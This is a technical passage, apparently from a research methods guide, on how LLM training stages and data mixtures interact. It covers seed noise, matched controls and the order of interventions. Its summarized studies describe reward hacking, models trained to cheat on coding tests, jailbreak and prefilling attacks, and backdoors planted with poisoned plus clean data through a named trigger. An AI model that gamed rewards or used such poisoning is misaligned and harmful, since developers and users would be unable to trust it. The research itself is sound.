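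Dividing by the available room for change doesn't solve the problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of the side effects of fine-tuning, divides each rise in bad behavior by the largest rise possible from the base model's rate. This helps compare behaviors that start at different rates, but it divides every change from the same starting rate by the same number, so any interaction remains.

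Multiplying effects can also give the wrong total. Researchers often judge training methods by compute efficiency, as Reflection AI does, and usually assume that separate gains multiply. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They changed one component at a time in a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measured each one's contribution. Multiplying these gains by each other and by the gain from replacing an LSTM, an older design, with an early-style Transformer predicts a 21.7-fold total gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

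Nearly all of the shortfall comes from four components, whose separate gains multiply to 3.55 but which together gave only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates what each part contributes. The size of the shortfall is less certain than its direction, because the 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, and individual training curves give 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55.

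### Run-to-run noise

Suppose developers train n models for each of the four combinations, changing only the random seed, and the outcome varies between these runs with standard deviation s. The average for each combination then has variance s²/n. The interaction adds two of these averages and subtracts the other two, so its variance is 4s²/n. The main effect is half of a similar sum, which makes its variance a quarter as large. The standard errors, assuming independent runs, are:

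- main effect: s/√n
- simple effect: √2 × s/√n
- interaction: 2s/√n

Measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect therefore takes four times as many runs. If the interaction is also half as large, detecting it as reliably takes 16 times as many. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) shows that a study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. When such a study finds a statistically significant interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times the true value.

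The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction. In general, the factor is (2 × main effect ÷ interaction)². If an intervention has an effect of 40 points in one setting and none in the other, the main effect is 20, the interaction is 40, and both take the same number of runs to detect. When an effect changes sign between settings, no change of scale can remove the interaction. Such an interaction is always more than twice the main effect, so it takes fewer runs to detect. Confirming the change of sign takes more evidence than detecting the interaction, because the effect in each setting has to be clearly different from zero.

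Changing only the seed can move safety scores by several points. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on harmless instruction data, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled, and in the most extreme case the share ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for three safety recipes and found differences of up to 8.0 points in how often models refused harmless requests, but at most 2.3 points in how often they gave harmful responses, so s has to be measured separately for each outcome. Even 2.3 points is more than the 0.8-point gap between the log-odds prediction and the result in Weng and colleagues' ablation, so the "slight synergy" in the table could easily be noise.

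Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) made the largest measurement, in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took 1B models pretrained on 25 different datasets, with three pretraining seeds for each, and gave every model the same safety training with two post-training seeds. They then measured how often each of the 150 models failed to refuse a jailbreak. As an estimate of its dataset's average, a single model's failure rate had a standard error of 3.44 points. When they compared two datasets using one model from each, the order was the opposite of that given by the six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

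With that much noise and one model per combination, the estimated interaction would have a standard error of about 6.9 points and a 95% margin of error of about ±13.5 points. Three independent runs per combination would still leave a margin of nearly ±8 points.

Developers also have to repeat the training stage they want to study. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in failure rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. Three separate pretraining runs, each with its own post-training, cut the standard error from 3.44 to 1.99 points. Given the same variance split, three rounds of post-training on a single pretrained model would cut it only to about 3.0. Repeating only post-training, which takes less compute, therefore makes the result of a pretraining filter look more certain than it is. Reusing the same seed doesn't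 solve this either. When Chang and colleagues pretrained a model again from its own seed, the prompts that broke the new model overlapped with those that broke the original only slightly more than when they used a different seed.

The previous section recommended saving computation by using the same pretrained model for the runs with and without a later stage. This also cancels some noise. If a pretraining run happens to produce an unusually safe model, both scores shift and the difference between them may barely change. But the later stage's effect can also vary between pretraining runs, and measuring that variation requires more pretraining runs.

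Confirming a small interaction can take many training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks interpreting differences between datasets. They then trained one configuration three times with different seeds and got 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% accuracy, a wider range than any difference they had been interpreting. They calculated that reliably detecting a 6.3-point effect in a simple comparison would take about 11 seeds per version. An interaction of the same size would take about 21 seeds for each of four combinations, or 84 models.

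Some outcomes are less noisy. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tests a method for making safety training less sensitive to a prompt's template. Over three seeds, the paper's measure of this sensitivity fell from 23.80 ± 2.36 to 11.92 ± 1.04. If all four combinations varied about this much, three seeds each would be enough to detect an interaction of roughly 5 points.

Developers should spread repeats evenly over the four combinations. With one run of each, the interaction's standard error is 2s. Training the full pipeline ten times and the other three combinations once each lowers it only to 1.76s and takes 13 runs, while training each combination three times lowers it to 1.15s and takes 12.

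More test questions or sampled answers can't replace these repeats, though they do reduce evaluation noise, which is considerable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that at a common setting for random sampling, models switched between refusing and complying 19.4% of the time. But a thousand samples from one model measure that model precisely without showing what the next training run would produce. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* acknowledges that its intervals have this limitation, because each fine-tuned model comes from a single seed.

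Noise can look like an interaction when one effect is statistically significant and another is not. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with two seeds each to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. In Llama-3.1-70B, the effect on a ten-point scale was 0.99 points with one seed, which was not significant, and a significant 2.06 with the other. If those two runs had also differed in some second intervention, a careless reader could have concluded that insecure code causes misalignment only when that intervention is present. A test for an interaction has to compare the two effects with each other rather than each with zero.

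### Unmatched training

A team that adds 5,000 examples to a fine-tuning set usually also lengthens training, stretches the learning-rate schedule and shrinks the share of everything else in the mix. These side effects can make two datasets appear to interact when their contents don't.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest how extra training could be mistaken for an interaction. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40. It showed no significant misalignment by then, but misalignment rose sharply afterward. If two datasets of insecure code each had enough examples for six steps, a model trained on either one might stop before misalignment begins, while training on both would take it past that point. This would look like a synergy, but 12 steps on the first kind of code alone might have done the same. The learning rate also matters. For GPT-4o,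 cutting it to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment while keeping 97.7% of task performance.

A matched control keeps these other factors the same. For two datasets, A and B, every run gets the same shared data plus two slots of fixed size. The first slot holds either A or a neutral substitute, and the second holds either B or a neutral substitute. All four runs have the same number of steps, the same schedule and the same proportion of shared data. If the interaction persists with a different substitute, it probably comes from A and B.

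The substitute should resemble the original in everything except the property that developers want to test. Schreiber and Goldstein compared insecure code with secure code. The secure code also made models somewhat less aligned, and they counted only the difference between the two effects. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in their harmless datasets but replaced the human-written answers with the model's own. Fine-tuning on these did much less damage to safety, so most of the damage came from the human-written answers rather than from fine-tuning itself. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) uses an even closer match. Its control models are trained on the same prompts in the same order for the same number of updates, and only the labels attached to the prompts differ.

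A difference in the length of training answers can create an apparent interaction. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14B model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model recovered within 40 safe examples and stayed aligned when the risky advice returned, as if the safe training had protected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

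Matching the amount of data can change what an experiment measures. *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (2026) compared a new way of building training questions, which produced about 80,000 usable examples, with random construction, which stopped at about 18,000. With the full sets, the new method looked much better. At 18,000 examples each, the scores were 22.66% and 22.51%, so the advantage came from having more data rather than better data. The full-set comparison is useful to a developer choosing a method, who may care how much data it yields, but attributing the gain to the quality of the examples requires the matched comparison.

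An ablation can't always hold everything else fixed. *When Context Misleads* (2026) trains a model on three objectives and ablates them one at a time, giving every version 2,400 updates with the same seeds and schedule. When one objective is removed, the weights on the others are raised to keep the total constant, so the ablation also strengthens the remaining objectives. Leaving their weights unchanged would have avoided this but reduced the total. If an interaction appears under only one of these choices, it may come from the weighting. The paper also tests whether sampling some examples in matched pairs matters, using a control that samples the same examples separately in the same proportions, so that only the pairing changes.

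Whole training stages can have matched controls too. In Weng and colleagues' ablation, the model with both stages had about 156 steps of SFT and 40 of reinforcement learning, so it trained longer than either single-stage model. A better comparison for the second stage would be 40 steps of reinforcement learning with random rewards. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used this kind of control. Real rewards cut the share of answers without the requested format from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards left it flat, so the improvement came from the rewards, not just from further training.

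Identical settings can make a comparison unfair, because a learning rate that suits the full recipe may suit an ablated one badly. An intervention will then seem to work only in the recipe for which developers tuned the learning rate. Gundlach and colleagues reduced this risk by testing at least three learning rates for every ablation and keeping the best. Matching tuning effort, as they did, is better than matching the learning rate when the purpose is to compare recipes at their best.

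## Interactions found between training stages

The strongest evidence of interactions between stages concerns pretraining data and post-training, so an investigator who can cross only one pair of stages should usually start with that pair. Many published results, however, show only that a pretraining effect persisted through post-training. If A is a pretraining intervention and B is post-training, A's effect persists when v(AB) differs from v(B). Checking this takes two models, while measuring an interaction takes four. An effect that persists can still be much larger or smaller than it was before post-training.

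### Pretraining data and post-training

*Alignment Pretraining* tested whether text about AI in the pretraining data changes how a model behaves when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. The study compared four versions of a 6.9B model, each pretrained on different data. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. In one version's documents the AIs took misaligned actions, and in the other's they took aligned ones. All four versions then went through the same SFT and DPO. The evaluation used 2,671 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action.

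| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices before post-training | Misaligned choices after | Gap from ordinary text before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% | | |
| AI discussion filtered out | 30.9% | 31.4% | −13.8 | −9.6 |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 50.8% | 26.8% | +6.1 | −14.2 |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9.2% | 12.4% | −35.5 | −28.6 |

The post-training figures are for models given the system prompt "You are an AI assistant," which is the closest match to the base models' prompts.

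The paper describes the effects of pretraining as dampened but persistent, which is accurate for the filter and the aligned documents. The advantage from the aligned documents shrank by 6.9 points. A floor effect doesn't fully explain this, because the documents divided the odds of a misaligned choice by about 8 before post-training but only about 5 after it. The size of the interaction depends on the prompt. With no system prompt, the advantage after post-training was 21.7 points, so it had shrunk by 13.8.

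The misaligned documents raised misalignment before post-training and lowered it afterward. This interaction was −20.3 points, and no monotone change of scale can remove it. On 1,503 further questions, for which the researchers had generated no matching documents, the misaligned documents made almost no difference before post-training, but after it they lowered the misalignment rate from 38.8% to 19.1%. This resembles the result with toxic pretraining data, and the researchers suggest that the cause may be the same.

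There are three reasons to doubt this sign change. The researchers trained only one model of each version, and their error margins reflect variation in prompt wording, not variation between training runs. The sign change also appeared only when the misaligned documents were spread throughout pretraining. When the researchers added them during midtraining alone, the finished model chose the misaligned action 46.8% of the time, 5.8 points more often than the model with ordinary text. And in the model that showed the sign change, misalignment had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, while the model was still training on misaligned documents. The researchers couldn't explain this drop, so something unusual may have happened in that run before post-training began. A second pretraining run would be the best check.

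The same post-training (SFT and DPO) lowered misalignment by 24.0 points in one model and raised it by 3.2 in another. The researchers think the rise occurred because their post-training data dealt mainly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the aligned documents dealt with deception and power-seeking. Anyone who credits safety training with a given reduction in misalignment therefore has to specify which pretrained model it started from.

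Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, measured an interaction with a full two-by-two design. They pretrained 1.7B models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. For some models, they split this text into short passages, had a small classifier label each one safe or unsafe after the passage, and followed each unsafe label with a signal to stop writing. They also added these "safety reflections" to the SFT responses of some models. One of their tests was a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first few characters of a harmful answer and the model continues it. The table shows how often each model complied.

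| | Ordinary SFT | SFT with reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 64.24% | 17.68% |
| Pretraining with reflections | 65.45% | 7.47% |
| Effect of reflections in pretraining | +1.21 | −10.21 |

Reflections in pretraining reduced compliance only when the SFT data also contained reflections. The interaction is a synergy of −11.42 points, and it is also clear in log-odds. Reflections in pretraining left the odds of compliance almost unchanged with ordinary SFT but cut them by 62% when SFT also had reflections. The result was more extreme on one benchmark under another attack, which automatically searches for a string that defeats the model's refusals. There, reflections in pretraining raised compliance from 35.70% to 60.15% with ordinary SFT but lowered it from 7.41% to 1.56% with reflections in SFT.

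The paper's main text concentrates on the two models with reflections in SFT, and those two alone can't show that the benefit depends on SFT. Li, Tang and colleagues explain the dependence by the difference between pretraining and SFT data. If the SFT responses contain no reflections, SFT doesn't reinforce producing them. Investigators should suspect a similar interaction whenever pretraining teaches a behavior that is absent from the post-training data.

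They also tested whether the habit survives further fine-tuning. Both models with reflections in SFT kept it after fine-tuning on grade-school math. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the model that had learned to reflect only in SFT soon stopped doing so, while the model that had also learned it in pretraining kept the habit better. But these tests assume that the model's provider controls the fine-tuning, mixes about 30 of its own SFT examples into the customer's data, and starts each response with the marker that opens a reflection. Without these last two measures, compliance by the model with reflections in both stages rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning, and from 7% to 79.50% after harmful fine-tuning. The claim that pretraining made the safeguard durable therefore applies to a model whose provider keeps control of it, and would be wrong for one that anyone can download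 and change.

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filter for dual-use biology and a post-training safeguard called circuit breaking, both separately and together. Circuit breaking scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology text, whereas fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, even when the text came from Wikipedia. However, the filtered models could answer a dangerous question when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and circuit breaking prevented this. Models with both safeguards resisted each attack on its own, but no model resisted the two attacks together.

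Whether filtering and circuit breaking show synergy depends on the outcome measured. The filter provides nearly all the protection on the fine-tuning test, and circuit breaking provides nearly all of it on the test with a passage in the prompt, so neither test alone suggests much synergy. Synergy appears when the outcome is the success rate of whichever single attack works best. Each safeguard alone then reduces that rate only a little, because the attacker can choose the other attack, but the two together reduce it a lot. If attackers can combine attacks, even both safeguards achieve little. O'Brien and colleagues call the methods complementary, which describes their coverage of different attacks well but is not an estimate of an interaction.

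They also suggest when filtering is likely to have a lasting effect. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so removing them leaves little for later training to restore. A propensity, such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, can emerge without any particular facts. If they are right, crossing a filter with post-training is most important when the outcome is a propensity. *Alignment Pretraining* supports this only partly, since filtering out discussion of AI changed a propensity and most of the effect remained after post-training.

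### Safety training before and after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can teach a model reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. Wider misbehavior sometimes follows, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that it can survive later safety training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave ordinary RLHF with chat-style prompts to a model that had learned to hack and become misaligned. The model then behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools to carry out longer jobs.

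That finding is about whether misalignment persists through RLHF. To estimate an interaction, researchers would also have to give the same RLHF to a model that had never learned to hack. Such a model would have little misalignment to remove, so the two interventions would appear to interact when measured in percentage points, even if RLHF worked equally well on every kind of misalignment. The difference between chat and agentic tests is more informative because it shows that RLHF can remove misalignment as measured by one outcome but not by another.

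Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied the reverse order, with safety training first. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, character training that taught it five rules through synthetic documents, SFT and reinforcement learning. Two of the rules were to avoid harm and never to game an evaluation. They then used further reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking these rules.

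In one version, the training rewarded answers to harmful requests rewritten as math problems. The original model gave harmful answers to 8% of such requests before this training and 82% after 60 steps. The character-trained models started lower and reached 60% after 60 steps, but had nearly caught up by 120 steps. Character training therefore lowered the rate by at most 8 points at the start, 22 points halfway through, and almost nothing at the end. An investigator would find a protective interaction after 60 steps and none after 120, so a claim about how two stages interact should say how long each one lasted.

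The rule against harm doesn't explain the delay, because character training without that rule slowed the learning about as much. The delay might come from another part of character training or simply from the extra training. Character training also affected the models' reasoning. In the character-trained models, 92% of harmful answers followed an argument that the models' rules didn't apply, compared with 34% in the original model. Models with almost the same rate of harmful answers can therefore differ in ways that earlier training helps explain.

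In the other version, the models trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate on a set of impossible coding problems rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to cheat too. But on short written tasks unlike the coding environments, the character-trained models still cheated less than the original model. As in the Anthropic study, the later stage had the stronger effect in settings that resembled its training data, and the effects of earlier training lasted longer elsewhere. Investigators should therefore test both kinds of setting before deciding that a later stage has erased the effects of an earlier one.

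Other studies that Khursheed and colleagues review also give mixed results on whether training effects persist. The effects of training on documents about a model's constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness, and those of training against scheming weakened only slightly after later capabilities training. But capabilities training washed out some alignment effects from midtraining, and a small share of conflicting fine-tuning data erased them. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that earlier safety training can change later misalignment in either direction, depending on the design of the reinforcement learning environment. An investigator who studies safety training and reinforcement learning should therefore test every combination of the two in the environments the developer uses.

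### When the order changes the result

In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of methods for modifying a trained model. The three kinds of method were knowledge editing, which changes particular facts; unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge; and compression, which reduces the memory or computation needed to run the model. One form of compression is pruning, which sets many of the model's weights to zero. In one test on Llama-3 8B, they edited facts with a method called MEMIT and pruned a quarter of the weights. The edit success score was 70.11% when they edited first and 94.59% when they pruned first.

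Other results in the paper cast doubt on this difference. Heavier pruning should do more damage, yet pruning 35% of the weights after editing left a score of 85%, and the opposite order gave 86%. On two other models, the order changed the score by one point or less. Editing by ordinary fine-tuning gives stronger evidence that order matters. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues pruned 45% of the weights, these edits scored 65% if they came before pruning and 94% if they came after. With 55% pruned, the scores were 31% and 80%. This is probably because pruning can damage an existing edit, while a later edit can adapt to the remaining weights.

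The notation v(S) can't express this result. A set has no order, so "edit and prune" can have only one value. The remedy is to define the outcome for a sequence, writing v(A→B) when A comes first. Two interventions then have five values instead of four. With fine-tuning as the editing method and 45% pruning, they are:

- v(none) = 2%
- v(edit) = 99%
- v(prune) = 2%
- v(edit→prune) = 65%
- v(prune→edit) = 94%

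Each order has its own interaction, v(A→B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none). It is −34 points when editing comes first and −5 when pruning comes first. The 29-point difference is the order effect. The simple effect of an intervention also depends on its position in the sequence. Editing an already pruned model raises the score by 92 points, but making the same edit before pruning raises it by only 63.

If developers use each stage at most once, four stages give 16 possible sets, but 65 possible sequences once order counts. Kolbeinsson and colleagues tried all six orders of MEMIT, pruning and unlearning on a version of Llama-3 trained to follow instructions. Edit success ranged from 74.82% to 99.10%, so a complete list of the interventions, without their order, left a good deal of the result unexplained.

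Some dependence on order is built into gradient training, because each stage calculates its gradients on the model that the earlier stages produced. Suppose A and B each take one small training step with learning rate η. Let g_A and g_B be their gradients at the starting weights, and let H_A and H_B describe how their losses curve. Both orders move the weights by −η(g_A + g_B) to a first approximation. The final weights after A→B minus those after B→A are approximately

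η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

This difference can grow as stages get longer or use larger steps. Like the interaction between data sources, it nearly vanishes in short proxy runs with a tiny learning rate, so such runs may miss order effects too.

The effects of fine-tuning on ordinary tasks also depend on the order of the tasks. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned two models on code, German summaries and science questions, in all six orders. These tasks are harmless, but such training can weaken a model's refusals. After all three tasks, Mistral-7B fulfilled between 57.9% and 76.2% of harmful requests, depending on the order, and Llama-3-8B fulfilled between 19.6% and 52.1%. They repeated only one order with other seeds, so some of this spread is noise, though Llama's 32-point range is more than seeds usually produce.

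Much of the variation depended on which task came last. If that holds for another pipeline, investigators can begin by varying only the final stage. For three tasks, this takes three sequences instead of six. They should be more careful when one of the stages is safety training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite an earlier study by Ung and colleagues, in which task training damaged safety more when it came after safety training than before it. The order of DPO and GRPO also mattered in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

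The effect of dataset order can depend on the training method. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on four datasets in two different orders. With randomly selected training examples, the rate was 7.8% in the first order and 15.5% in the second. With a method that discourages changes to important weights, the first order was worse, at 15.5% compared with 12.8%. With the paper's own method of choosing examples by their gradients, order hardly mattered, at 1.0% and 0.8%. The best order with one training method may therefore not be the best with another.

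Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested two ways of protecting safety during this kind of training, separately and together. One trains the model on examples of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The other, called distillation, trains the model to match the original model's output probabilities on those examples. On Mistral, the examples alone cut harmful compliance to 51.1 points below the original model's rate, but raised refusals of harmless requests by 53.4 points. Distillation alone lowered harmful compliance by 5.4 points and raised refusals of harmless requests by 5.1 points. The effects did not add when the two methods were combined. The combination caused fewer unnecessary refusals than the examples alone, but also reduced harmful compliance less. To check that extra training steps weren't responsible, they included a control with the same number of updates and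 neither form of protection.

### Stages that combine almost additively

Some interventions hardly interfere with each other. Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined MEMIT with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts the model's internal activity on text about dangerous subjects. On questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, the unmodified model scored 58%, the model edited with MEMIT 57% and the model with RMU 29%. If the effects added, a model with both would score 28%. The measured scores were 29.3% with editing first and 30.1% with unlearning first. The edits also remained effective, with success scores of 95.6% with editing first and 96.9% with unlearning first, compared with 89% for editing alone.

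The order of the two methods made almost no difference even when Kolbeinsson and colleagues made them change the same layers of the model, instead of different layers as in the main experiment. They conclude that the methods combine well because each one is precise and targets different knowledge. Another unlearning method, which trains the model directly against the unwanted text while trying to preserve its performance on other text, combined badly with editing. Reversing the order changed edit success by 40 points with MEMIT and by 67 points with fine-tuning. Whether the effects of editing and unlearning are additive therefore depends on the particular methods.

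Additivity is harder to achieve when both interventions strongly affect the same outcome. *Alignment Pretraining* tests this by combining filtering with the documents about aligned AI. Before post-training, adding the two effects in percentage points predicts a misalignment rate of −4.6%, which is impossible. Adding them in log-odds predicts 5.3%, and the measured rate was 4.2%. After post-training, the log-odds prediction was 8.5% and the measured rate was 10.6%. The effects are close to additive in log-odds, but again only for one version of the recipe. When the researchers added the aligned documents at the very end of pretraining, filtering raised the base model's misalignment rate from 0.9% to 2.8%.

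The effects of training stages on behavior need not add even when their weight changes do, because a model's behavior is not a linear function of its weights. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained a LoRA adapter, a compact set of changes to the model's weights, for each of three tasks, and merged each adapter into the model before starting the next task. The final weights are exactly the original weights plus the three sets of changes. But subtracting the first adapter does not recover the model that would have existed without the first task, because the second and third adapters were trained with the first already in place.

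Developers can remove that dependence by training every adapter separately from the same original model and then adding the changes together, since the order of addition makes no difference. Attribution also takes much less compute, because eight training runs are enough to build all 256 combinations of eight adapters and measure every interaction. But if the real pipeline trains its stages one after another, each stage learns from a different starting point, and developers need at least a few sequential runs to find out whether interactions measured between separately trained adapters also occur there.

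## Training data whose effect depends on the rest of the mixture

Interactions also occur within a single dataset, where examples that have almost no effect on their own can change a model's behavior when combined with others. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on two kinds of examples. The "poisoned" examples come from a source associated with some trait, such as a model that always answers in German, and their prompts all share a feature called the trigger. The "clean" examples have the same format but neither the trigger nor the trait. The poisoned examples alone taught the models little or nothing of the trait. Adding clean examples created a backdoor, meaning the models showed the trait when a prompt contained the trigger.

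### Clean examples that create a backdoor

In the main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept 5,000 answers that contained only numbers, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them, and asked it ordinary questions. It never answered in German, even to Michael. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never did so for other users. Number lists can carry a preference for German because of subliminal learning, in which a model passes a trait to another model through data with no visible connection to the trait, provided both start from the same weights.

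The outcome is 0% with neither kind of list, 0% with either kind alone and 72% with both, so the interaction is 72 points. A leave-one-out ablation would attribute all 72 points to the poisoned lists and also all 72 to the clean ones. An add-one-in ablation would show no effect from either.

Adding 100,000 examples also lengthens training, so Clarke and colleagues trained a model on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture. It still never answered in German. They also tried 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones, and the rate never rose above 4.0%. They didn't repeat the control for training length with smaller amounts of clean data.

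They also kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate was 0% with no poisoned lists, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and fell back to 0% when all were. In a second set of runs, the rate at 30% was 36.7% and the peak came at 35%, so the shape of the curve is more certain than its height. Training on the poisoned lists alone, as a worst-case test of a suspicious dataset might do, would have missed the effect.

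Two further experiments show that the effect doesn't require subliminal learning. Earlier work had found that GPT-4.1 takes on a 19th-century persona after fine-tuning on outdated bird names. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 such examples with Michael as the user, and 8.1% of its answers to Michael showed the persona. When they added 20,000 examples in which other users got current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9%. In Gemma-3-4b, a smaller Google model, the rate was 77.3% with the full mixture but 7.7% when the mixture had 100 outdated-name examples instead of 600, with the same total size and number of training steps. These rates come from a lenient automated judge. When the researchers checked 220 flagged answers from related Gemma runs by hand, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona.

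The other experiment used a small image classifier. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, labeled them all 7, and trained the classifier on these and on clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised the rate to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%. Every run had the same number of training steps.

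### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when models they had fine-tuned on insecure code praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions.

Developers can respond to bad data by diluting it with benign data, training on benign data afterward, or using inoculation prompting. Two 2025 papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, proposed this last method. The training prompts explicitly ask for the bad behavior, so the model learns to associate the behavior with the request and is less likely to show it when nobody asks.

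Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested all three remedies and found that they can leave a model that is misaligned only on prompts resembling its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for answers in a code template, the rate was 25.0%. The benign data therefore removed the misalignment on standard questions but not when the system prompt asked for the code template.

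Averaging across questions also obscures interactions on individual questions. The average rate of misalignment under the code template rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell by more than differences between seeds could explain.

The remedies still help. Training GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of benign chat, after it had trained on insecure code alone, cut its misalignment under the code template to 0.41%. Inoculation prompting also worked well on ordinary prompts, but Tan and colleagues could bring the misalignment back with a system prompt that mentioned writing code, even secure code.

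In the insecure-code experiments, the bad data was enough to misalign a model, and benign data narrowed the circumstances in which it misbehaved. Clarke and colleagues found a case where clean data made the misalignment appear. Their poisoned examples gamed the stated grading criterion on harmless tasks, under an inoculation prompt that made passing the grading script the only goal. The clean examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary assistant prompt. Every training set had 970 examples.

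When all 970 were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% were poisoned, the rate was 15.7%. One answer recommended waiting after a child might have swallowed a button battery. Under the assistant prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%. These figures come from each run's worst epoch out of five, which probably raises them by about one percentage point.

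So 194 poisoned examples did more harm than 970. If a developer had filtered out four out of five poisoned examples and replaced them with clean ones, misalignment under the inoculation prompt would have more than doubled.

### Why contrast matters

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a method that fits data while penalizing large coefficients. Every poisoned list contains both the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the poisoned data alone doesn't determine which of them goes with German. The penalty determines which link the model learns. A network presumably represents the whole task much more strongly than one name, so linking German to the task takes a smaller change to the model and incurs a smaller penalty.

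Let t be the part of the trait that the model links to the task, and g the part it links to the trigger. With n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones that match them exactly, the regression chooses t and g to minimize

n_p(1 − t − g)² + n_c t² + a t² + c g².

The first term is the error on poisoned examples, where the trait has level 1. The second is the error on clean examples, where the trait has level 0. The last two are the penalties, where a is much smaller than c. Suppose there are 20 poisoned examples, a = 1 and c = 10.

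| Clean examples | Linked to the task (t) | Linked to the trigger (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| 19 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 99 | 0.06 | 0.63 |

Without clean examples, the model links most of the trait to the task, because the penalty for linking the whole trait to the task is 1, compared with 10 for linking it to the trigger. Tests then miss the trait, because an ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but no list of numbers. Adding clean examples shifts the trait to the trigger, because each one adds an error if the model links the trait to the task.

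In general,

g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)),

where q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for an exact match. The formula also reproduces the rise and fall at a fixed total. With 100 examples, q = 1 and the same penalties, g is 0.09 if all are poisoned, 0.72 if half are, 0.47 if ten are and 0 if none are.

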